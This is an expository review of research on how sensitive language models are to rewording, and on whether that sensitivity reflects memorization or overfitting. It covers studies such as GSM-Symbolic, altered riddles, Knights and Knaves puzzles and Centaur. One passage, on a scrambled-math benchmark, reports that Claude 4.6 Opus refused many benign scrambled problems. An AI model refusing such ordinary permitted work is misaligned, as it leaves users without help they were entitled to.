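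Reasoning before answering makes models much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Turning on low-effort reasoning in GPT-5.4 also sharply reduced both, but going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation. At high effort, the calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one asked. Reasoning helps less with factual questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6.

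Of the six explanations, then, a performance failure best fits many of these flips, with the demand for an immediate answer as the auxiliary factor. A conceptual gap fits worse, because random letters can't supply a missing concept, yet they raised success rates about as often as they lowered them. This argument is weaker for multiple-choice tests, where a model that is guessing between two options may shift towards the right one by chance.

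Memorized answers don't explain the results well either. Different models train on much of the same public text, so if fragility came from how often a question appears there, they should share at least some fragile questions. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-4-12B, which share the same pretraining and presumably memorized many of the same benchmark questions. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between the changes in the two versions. Instruction tuning also made the model less stable while raising its accuracy. Questions with stable results are harder to interpret, because adding random strings doesn't change the question's own wording, and a model that had memorized the answer to that exact wording might also be stable.

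## When is sensitivity to wording a sign of overfitting?

The random strings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not change the questions. Other researchers have reworded the questions, seen scores drop, and concluded that the models overfit. They use "overfit" in at least three senses. A model may overfit its training text, so that it gets better at predicting those documents while getting worse at predicting new ones. It may overfit a benchmark, and score higher there than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Or it may overfit one wording of a question, and do worse on other wordings with the same meaning. Testing each claim requires a different comparison, and a model can overfit in one of these ways without the others.

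### The training text

People often treat memorization as a symptom of overfitting. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained the models themselves, so they knew what text each one was trained on. The models had between 125 million and 13 billion weights, and the main dataset was WikiText-103, with about 103 million tokens.

To measure memorization, they gave the model the text before each token in the training data and counted the token as memorized if the model ranked it as the most probable next one. A model that got 900 out of 1,000 tokens right would have memorized 90% of the text. They also tracked the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on a separate set of documents. They defined the start of overfitting as the first pass through the training data after which perplexity on those documents rose.

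Larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the text. As in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, memorization started before overfitting, and larger models generally memorized more of the text before overfitting began. The models memorized nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that nouns and numbers help identify a particular passage, and memorization sped up when they put a unique number in front of each passage. If they're right, the names and numbers in Maya's problem are good cues for recalling it.

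Their measure is looser than Ghosh and colleagues', though, because it also counts tokens that a model could have guessed from knowing English. The comparison with overfitting also comes only from WikiText-103, a dataset small enough to train on many times.

Overfitting can be checked without a prompt, by measuring how well a model predicts new documents. A model whose predictions are still improving may fail on a reworded exam question, because that question contributes almost nothing to an average over millions of tokens.

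### One wording of a question

"Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that had learned to map a question's meaning to its answer would respond to both in the same way. If it were sampled many times, it would give each answer as often under one phrasing as under the other.

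They define the model's answer distribution for a meaning as the average over its phrasings:

Q(c) = [Q(t₁) + Q(t₂) + … + Q(tₘ)] ÷ m

Here c is the meaning, t₁ to tₘ are the ways of phrasing it, and each Q gives the probability of every possible answer. The formula simplifies by giving all phrasings equal weight, though people use some far more often than others. Nobody can list every phrasing, so Cox and colleagues estimate the average from a few paraphrases and a few answers to each.

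The variation among these answers has two parts. Some of it is between phrasings, because the typical answer differs from one phrasing to another. The rest is within phrasings, because the model gives different answers to identical text. To measure both, Cox and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and calculate the variance. The prompt sensitivity ratio is the share of the variance that lies between phrasings:

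ratio = (variance between phrasings + ε) ÷ (total variance + 2ε)

The constant ε, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero when every answer is the same. For a yes-or-no question with two phrasings, we can count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

| Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Variance between | Variance within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Always "no" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| "Yes" half the time | "Yes" half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
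| Always "yes" | Always "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the two phrasings give opposite answers with certainty, their averages are 1 and 0. Each is 0.5 away from the overall average, so the variance between phrasings is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. When both phrasings give 50/50, their averages are equal and all the variance is within phrasings. The average distribution Q(c) is half "yes" and half "no" in both cases, but the ratio is almost 1 in the first and almost 0 in the second. The ratio of 0.5 in the last row is an artifact of the formula, because only the constants are left when a model never changes its answer.

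These figures assume we know the exact probabilities. With only a few answers per phrasing, the averages will differ a bit by chance. Cox and colleagues therefore compare the ratio with a baseline of 1 divided by the number of answers per phrasing, which is 17% for six answers and 50% for two.

They then asked whether the variation in a model's answers predicts its mistakes. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 Google search queries from Natural Questions. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more variation than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure would score 50%, and a perfect one 100%. In the table, the model answers each question 12 times, either all under one phrasing or twice under each of six.

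| Model | TriviaQA, one phrasing | TriviaQA, six phrasings | Natural Questions, one phrasing | Natural Questions, six phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 87.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 79.2 | 83.6 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

For GPT-3.5, even six answers to six different phrasings predicted mistakes on TriviaQA slightly better (84.9) than 12 answers to one phrasing. A model can confidently repeat the same wrong answer under one wording and give a different answer under another, so rewording a question is more informative than repeating it. Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied, but it reduced accuracy somewhat, whereas paraphrasing did not.

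Extra phrasings helped the chat version of Llama 2 by 4 to 5 points but barely helped the base version, which had only been through pretraining. The chat version also had a higher prompt sensitivity ratio in every setting. Cox and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training may cause overfitting.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks that the chat version depends more on wording. With two phrasings and six answers to each, it was 32.1% for the chat version and 25.5% for the base version on Natural Questions. A question that always gets the same answer scores 50% in this setting, far above the 17% baseline. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that often repeats the same answer will look more prompt-sensitive for that reason alone. This could raise the chat version's ratio, because training on human feedback is known to make answers less varied. With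 six phrasings and two answers to each, the baseline is also 50%, so questions that always get the same answer should affect the average much less. The gap between the two versions then shrinks to 1.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA. The AUROC results don't have this problem, and they still suggest that the chat version is more sensitive to wording.

That dependence may or may not be overfitting. Cox and colleagues didn't know which phrasings were in the training data, so they couldn't check whether the models did better on familiar ones.

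### Answers that ought to change

A model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly stable under rewording. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, therefore also require answers to change when the user wants something different. They wrote 15 everyday questions with a blank in each. One asks how many 10-foot trucks to rent for a certain number of moving boxes, and filling the blank with 150, 500 or 1,000 changes what they call the user's purpose. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English, and kept 50 versions that differed as much as possible. Each model answered every version 50 times with each of the three values, for a total of 7,500 answers per question.

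They split the variance of these answers into three shares that add up to 100%. One comes from the change of purpose, one from the wording, and the remainder is variation among answers to the same prompt. These are the results for two Llama models on three of the questions:

| Question | Model | Purpose | Wording | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks for a number of boxes | Llama 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
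| Trucks for a number of boxes | Llama 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Federal tax on an income | Llama 8B | 59.3% | 1.8% | 38.9% |
| Federal tax on an income | Llama 70B | 93.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Travel time from a city to Sydney | Llama 8B | 0.1% | 5.8% | 94.0% |
| Travel time from a city to Sydney | Llama 70B | 0.1% | 9.2% | 90.7% |

The 8B model's purpose share shows that its answers to the truck question hardly depended on the number of boxes, so its small wording share doesn't mean it handled the question well. The wording share also hides how much rewording changed the answers, because the 8B model's total variance was about 3,410, compared with 2.4 for the 70B model. Rewording shifted the 8B model's average answer by about 13 trucks (one standard deviation), and the 70B model's by about a quarter of a truck. A few extreme answers could account for much of the 8B figure.

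Interpreting the purpose share also requires knowing the correct answers. If the cities in the Sydney question are all about equally far from Sydney, a good model should give nearly the same answer for each. Kunievsky and Evans don't check whether answers are correct, reasoning that a model trained on old data can be consistent but out of date.

Larger models generally had higher purpose shares, though not on every question. Kunievsky and Evans say that a model swayed by trivial changes of wording is probably overfitting to superficial patterns in its training data. Like Cox and colleagues, they measure how much the wording matters and infer the link to the training data.

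### Rewording a benchmark

A model can overfit a benchmark without having seen any of its answers. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of benchmarks, points out that training on example problems can teach a model statistical patterns specific to one test. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites a finding by Bi and colleagues that adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training data raised its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU by more than 10 points. Its score on TriviaQA, which has no answer options, did not change. A reworded MMLU question still has four options, so a rewording test would miss this kind of overfitting.

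Rewording tests check for a narrower kind of overfitting. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) present one called the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, or C-BOD. It rewrites each question while keeping the meaning and the correct answer, and a setting controls how strongly it distorts the text. A model counts as overfitted if it does significantly worse on the rewritten questions. The first version, from February 2025, tested 26 models on MMLU, and Cohen-Inger and colleagues later extended the test to two datasets and three rewriting models. They conclude that high-scoring models may rely too much on memorized patterns.

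Using several rewriters is sensible, because one might write awkwardly or change the meaning. But high-scoring models can also lose more points. On a four-option test, a model that scores 30% is only 5 points above guessing, so its score has little room to fall. The design also lacks a control set of questions that no model had seen. If the same rewriting lowered scores just as much on those questions, the drop wouldn't be specific to the benchmark.

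In March 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reported a larger effect. Surface changes to MMLU questions lowered six models' scores by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper presents this as evidence that the models partly rely on familiar wording. However, law and ethics questions often depend on exact wording, so they may be the easiest to damage by rewording.

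A more direct approach is to write new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduces GSM1k, a dataset that imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of over 8,000 school maths problems much like Maya's. The GSM1k problems weren't released, which makes them less likely to end up in training data. If a model does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, overfitting to GSM8K is a natural explanation, as long as the two sets are equally difficult.

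### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-problem test, then ran 25 models on all of them, always with the same eight worked examples in the prompt.

For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was above the centre of the range for the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also argue that the models match problems to solution steps from their training data and don't reason logically. Accuracy stayed much closer to the original level when the researchers changed only the names than when they changed the numbers. This is evidence against a simple dependence on the exact text, because a new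 name changes the text but not the solution.

They also found the variation in scores between versions striking, but chance alone can produce variation this large. The gap between the best and worst version was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

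In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (May 2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez tested whether the drop was statistically significant. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one problem are not independent. In this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions.

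That is still far more than the one in 20 we'd expect by chance, although the results are not independent because all the models answered the same questions. The other 12 models may also have been affected, since a real drop of a few points could easily have gone undetected with only 100 original problems.

Their other objection is that the new versions contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measure this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits in a problem. This gives 2.26 for Maya's original problem, with 12, 5 and 3, and 2.40 for the version with 14, 6 and 3. After they accounted for this measure, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so those models may have been bad at arithmetic rather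 than overfitted.

Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as computer code. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four versions. The best candidates for overfitting are Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, which showed the drop only with the standard prompt and were fully or partly immune to the effect of large numbers. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these results except that the two models reproduce patterns from training, but they say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to format. A drop that is no longer significant may also have shrunk only slightly. All the models they tested were fairly old and had under 30 billion weights.

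*GSM-Symbolic* reports its largest drops in accuracy after an irrelevant remark was added to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and got 185. Accuracy fell for every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by up to 65%. Chance can't explain a drop that large, but overfitting to GSM8K isn't an obvious explanation either. Subtracting any number that comes with a "but" looks more like a shortcut, which would cause the same error in a completely new problem.

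### Scrambled text and newer models

Grade-school problems are now too easy to tell the best models apart. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and altered the text in 13 ways that a simple program can undo. Some changes are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text in a grid where every second line runs backwards. For every change except "not not", the researchers explained the rule in the prompt and told the model to decode the text before solving the problem.

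Averaged over all 13 changes, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and by 53% for Nemotron-7B. For Claude 4.6 Opus it fell by 52%, mainly because the model refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts and refusals counted as wrong answers.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfit to standard formatting. But a model given scrambled text must also decode it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked through the grid horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. The mathematics was the same, so the vertical version was presumably harder to decode. All the models did relatively well on the vocabulary changes, which are the closest to ordinary rewording.

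Decoding also fills the prompt with extra text before the model starts on the mathematics. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in a row and graded only the last one. Every open model did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, even though the text was normal. So some of the drop in accuracy on scrambled problems might come from the amount of earlier work, which is a performance failure and has little to do with how familiar the format is.

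### What a held-out comparison would need

When the training data are unknown, researchers can't tell which test items a model has already seen, so calling a drop in accuracy "overfitting" is a guess about its cause. It is safer to say that C-BOD and the Robust Reasoning Benchmark measure a fall in accuracy when questions are reworded.

To justify the term "overfitting", a researcher could write a large set of questions, split it at random, train a model on one half only, and compare its scores on the two halves. The random split makes the halves equally difficult on average, with numbers of similar size. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. They can publish one half and wait for the next model, but they won't know whether the developer trained on it, and testing the model on the private half means sending those questions to the developer.

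The researcher should then reword both halves. In this invented example, rewording lowers the score by 10 points on the half used in training and by 3 points on the other half.

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Half used in training | 90% | 80% |
| Half held back | 82% | 79% |

The 3 points are the ordinary effect of rewording, perhaps because the new text is clumsier. The other 7 points are evidence of overfitting to the original wording. If the half used in training had scored 87% after rewording, the drop would have been 3 points in both halves. The model would still score 8 points higher on questions from its training, but that advantage would not depend on their wording. A rewording test without the held-back half would not have shown this advantage.

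Such a test needs many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 80% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 900 questions in each half. Detecting a five-point difference in how much rewording lowers accuracy in each half can take even more.

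## When does a model repeat a learned answer to a changed question?

A model can fail on a reworded question for many reasons, most of which don't involve memory. It is less likely to give the old answer by accident when the new question has a different one. For example, the old answer might be 10, and the new question might say that Maya starts with 14 apples, gives away 6 and buys 3. Careless arithmetic might produce 5, 8, 17 or 23, but adding and subtracting the numbers in the question can't produce 10. A model that still answers 10 probably got it from somewhere other than the new problem.

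The obvious reason for a model to repeat the old answer to a changed question is that it memorized that answer. It may also overlook the changed word, even in a question it has never seen, or treat the change as a typo and answer the question the user seems to have meant. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a model gives the old answer when it can't have memorized the original question, but few studies include this baseline.

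### Code that still passes the old tests

LeetCode is a website of programming exercises, and solutions to many of them are easy to find online. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 of these problems in up to ten cumulative steps each. They used three kinds of edit. Progressive deletion removes a tenth of the words at each step. A lexical flip swaps one pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", which should change the task. Jargon inflation replaces an everyday word with an obscure technical one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flips and the jargon.

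Ismailov and Asanova also used two versions of each prompt. One kept the original name of the function that the model had to write, and the other replaced it with the neutral word "solved". Six models from 2025 produced 11,853 programs. The researchers ran each program on the tests for the original, unedited problem and counted a pass as reuse of the standard solution.

| Edit | Programs passing the original tests, function name kept | Function name hidden |
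|---|---|---|
| Progressive deletion | About 85% | 65% |
| Jargon inflation | 56% | 46% |
| Lexical flip | 46% | 34% |

The flips are the most informative edits because the old program should now be wrong. The models failed about 8 to 15% of the unedited problems, and a flip cut the pass rate roughly in half. They often adjusted to the change, but they also often failed to.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining 46% comes from memory. If a function still has a name like "maxProfit" while the text asks for a minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name has made a defensible choice. Hiding the name removes this conflict, so 34% is the better figure. Even then, other traces of the original problem remained, such as the function's inputs. Ismailov and Asanova also acknowledge that some edited problems may be compatible with the old tests. And a program that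 fails the old tests may be broken rather than a correct solution to the new problem.

The jargon results are even weaker evidence about memory. In one problem, the model must count the segments of a text, defined as unbroken runs of non-space characters. The edits changed "characters" to "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes", and every model kept splitting the text at the spaces. That is still the right solution for the first few of these words. Phonemes are units of sound, so a string of text contains none, and a human programmer would probably have split at the spaces too.

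Progressive deletion has a different problem, because the correct answer stays the same as words are removed. A model that recovers the task from a function name and a few other words may be recalling the problem or just guessing well. It is also unclear how much text was left. The paper describes 90% of the prompt as deleted by the end, but the procedure in its methods section, removing a tenth of the *remaining* words ten times, would leave 35%.

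Three of the six models were reasoning models or had reasoning switched on. According to the abstract, these models were less sensitive to changes of meaning, but their pass rate on the flips was only 1.6 points higher, which could be chance. The 4-point difference on jargon was statistically significant, but the right answer in those cases is often unclear.

### The same number in eleven languages

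School maths problems avoid some of this trouble because the answer is a single number. In the paired test by Liu and colleagues, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of the changed English problems without a reasoning trace and to 20% with one. The old answer was still right for about 10% of the changed problems, so the model wrongly repeated it on roughly 22% of them without a trace and 10% with one.

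The English results don't suggest that models memorize less as they grow, because the larger models were not noticeably less likely to repeat an old answer. When answering without a trace, the small, medium and large models repeated the old answer on 31%, 27% and 32% of the changed problems. The two larger models did handle new wording better, with 86% and 81% accuracy on the reworded problems, compared with 70% for the small model.

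A model can also repeat fewer old answers because it makes more mistakes, rather than because it has switched from recall to calculation. When the smallest model was allowed to write out its steps in Swahili, its old answers fell from 52% to 19%, but its accuracy on the reworded Swahili problems also fell, from 45% to 35%. It may have been making more mistakes in those steps. The share of *correct* answers to the changed problems would distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report only the share of old ones.

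The largest model correctly answered 85% of the reworded Japanese problems, but it gave the old answer to 47% of the changed ones, a higher rate than in any other language. When the model wrote out its steps, the rate fell to 26%, still the highest of any language. Perhaps this is because more of the Japanese edits failed to change the correct answer.

### Riddles without the trick

Riddles are useful for detecting stored answers because their solutions circulate with them. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle* and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Sunday" can simply mean the day he arrived.

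Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right, so the altered riddles weren't hard in themselves.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorized each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For the same increase in memorization, the odds of success were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. If the chance of success on both started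 at 50%, it would become 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

Familiarity with a riddle helps a model on the original version and hurts it on the changed one, which is better evidence for a memorized response than a drop in accuracy alone. Ordinary difficulty would lower both scores. But the most famous riddles may also sound most like riddles, so their style could cause some of the errors on the changed versions.

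The errors also fit that possibility. Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick where none was needed. However, the coding recorded only the type of reasoning, not whether the model gave the old answer. For example, answering that the cowboy's horse is called Monday reuses the trick without repeating the old answer. That looks more like a shortcut ("if it sounds like a riddle, find the catch") than a stored reply. Many items also end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a catch.

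Gemini 3.1 Pro usually left out the trick when an altered riddle didn't need it, while the other eight models still gave trick answers to more than a third of the altered riddles.

### Knights, knaves and a score for memorization

All these studies had to guess what the models had seen in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided guessing by training models on puzzles they had generated and testing them on other puzzles from the same generator.

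In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be telling the truth, because then Ann would also be a knight and her claim that he is a knave would be true. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Adding one word to Ben's statement reverses the answer. If he says, "We are not both knights," he can't be lying, because then they would both be knights. So Ben is a knight, and Ann is a knave because she called him one.

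Xie and colleagues' program makes changes of this kind automatically and computes the new answer. Their memorization score combines how many puzzles a model solves with how many of those it still solves after a small change:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (solved − solved in both versions) ÷ all puzzles

Here consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves in the changed version. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves just 5 of 100 puzzles can't score above 0.05, however it solved them.

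The score can also be well above zero when a model has memorized nothing. A model that works out every puzzle but succeeds only half the time will solve half the originals and then fail half of those after the change, which gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two versions are equally hard, this is the highest score that unreliable calculation alone can produce.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on this one type of puzzle, with 1,000 examples for most puzzle sizes. On the training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5, twice what unreliable reasoning alone could explain. Scores were generally lower on puzzles outside the training set, a baseline that the other studies lack. Changing a statement also hurt performance more than changing the names or the order of the sentences, as we'd expect if the models had stored answers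 to particular puzzles.

The score counts any failure on the changed puzzle, though, whether or not the model gave the old answer. When one edit made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got almost nothing right, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models assume in general that knights are honest. That would cause failures on new puzzles too, so a high score on this edit isn't a sign that the model remembered the original puzzle.

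### Do memorization and generalization grow together?

As training went on in these experiments, the models memorized more of the training puzzles and also solved more of the unseen ones. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually helped with other numbers as well. In one case, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, showing it only the questions and final answers. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. There are around 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so the model can't have stored them all.

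The two grow together partly because of how the score is calculated. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of its training puzzles, but only 10% in both versions. Its score is 0.30, and three quarters of its solutions are fragile. Later it solves all of them, and half in both versions. Its score is then 0.50, and half of its solutions are fragile. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama3-8B, whose score rose because it solved more puzzles, even though a smaller share of its solutions were fragile.

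Llama3-8B also got better at unseen puzzles when it was trained only on wrong answers. Each wrong answer had at least one person's role reversed, so many still contained some correct roles, and the model may have learned from those. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when half or fewer were.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, deliberately made models learn by rote. They invented facts such as "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" but replaced the relation with a meaningless symbol, so the model learned only "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After up to 20 passes through these pairs, they briefly trained the model on ordinary questions about some of the people, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

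The models could then also answer questions about the other people, even in wordings and languages that had not appeared in this second stage. More repetition in the first stage improved accuracy. For facts about authors, a model that had gone through the pairs three times in the first stage answered 35% of the reworded questions correctly after the second, compared with 98% for a model that had gone through them 20 times. When the second stage contained only one fact, repeated for eight passes, accuracy on reworded questions was still about 76%. The general effect held for eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

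The models had learned the pairs by pure repetition, yet they could still retrieve them through questions that looked nothing like the training text. This weakens the common argument that a correct answer to a paraphrase is a sign that the model hasn't merely memorized something. Questions about unrelated matters did not bring out the stored names any more than before. A question with a different meaning was therefore again a useful check, because the stored answer would have been wrong.

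The comparison is limited because a model can only answer correctly about an invented person's mother by recall, while for Maya's apples it can either repeat a stored answer or calculate one. The rote-trained models were also poor at using the facts in reverse. After training on some reversed examples, a model correctly answered only 26% of reversed questions about mothers, up from zero.

### Centaur and the missing instructions

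The same dispute has arisen in psychology over Centaur, a model built to predict human behavior, including mistakes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Given an experiment's instructions and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

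The study scored Centaur's predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the person's actual choice. For participants outside the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had built for specific tasks averaged 0.56 (57%).

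Binz and colleagues anticipated the objection that Centaur had just learned the 160 experiments. In one test, they replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. In another, they used a gambling task with three options, when Centaur had seen versions with two options and with more than three. They also tested it on logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did in all three tests. They concluded that it captures human behaviour across many domains and is a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

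These tests all gave Centaur sensible instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked what happens without them. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices, such as a bare series of key presses.
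- They replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

The last of these is a meaning-changing edit. A model that followed the new instruction would put nearly all its probability on J and badly mispredict the people who had pressed other keys. But Centaur predicted the participants' choices better than the specialized psychological models on all four tasks. It also beat those models on all four with no instructions, and on two with only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

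Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for this, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported it as overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data too precisely. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices it had never seen, so it had no stored answers for them. A pattern in people's earlier choices that helps predict the next one is better described as a shortcut. Xie and Zhu's preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also suggests a shortcut. In that study, Centaur still did much better than the baseline psychological models when the instructions lacked crucial information, though Liu and Ding point out that it might have inferred the task from the remaining text.

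Liu and Ding present good evidence for the shortcut, but their test with a misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt still included the record of earlier rounds, which showed the participant pressing other keys. Anyone predicting the participant's next move would reasonably conclude that they weren't following the rule about J. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, not to obey instructions itself. It also predicted people significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so the instructions and the record made some difference to its predictions.

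A fairer test would remove the human history and have the model continue from its own choices. Binz and colleagues had done this with Centaur in three tasks. In one, a gambling task about exploring unknown options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. So Centaur can do more than continue a series of human choices, though it had been trained on this task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS (2026)*, another critique, argues that deciding whether such results reflect cognition or just the dataset requires knowing how the training data were put together. Liu and Ding don't reject the general approach and ask only for more unusual test cases.

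### Common tasks and likely answers

A model can also repeat a familiar procedure rather than the answer to a particular question. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the rules of 11 standard tasks, including addition, which it set in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The models of the time could still do some of these "counterfactual" versions, but they did much worse than on the usual ones. The paper concludes that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

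*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation. It argues that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task, the input or the answer is common in such text, even if that shouldn't matter. One of its tests uses shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of two turns "cat" into "ecv". The decoding method is the same for any shift, but GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which is common online, than with a rare shift such as two. GPT-4 also did better when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, decoding 51% of messages correctly, compared with 13% when the text was an unlikely sequence.

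A 2024 follow-up by the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

One way to understand this is to treat the model as combining two kinds of evidence, as a reader does with bad handwriting:

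final odds = odds from the prompt × odds from experience

Suppose, as an invented example, that the letters in a coded message favour the correct but unusual sentence by 20 to 1, while the model's training favours a more ordinary sentence by 100 to 1. The ordinary sentence is then favoured 5 to 1 overall, and the model gets the message wrong. If the model decodes the letters one at a time, the evidence from the prompt might rise to 1,000 to 1, which would favour the correct sentence by 10 to 1 overall. This would explain why reasoning greatly reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

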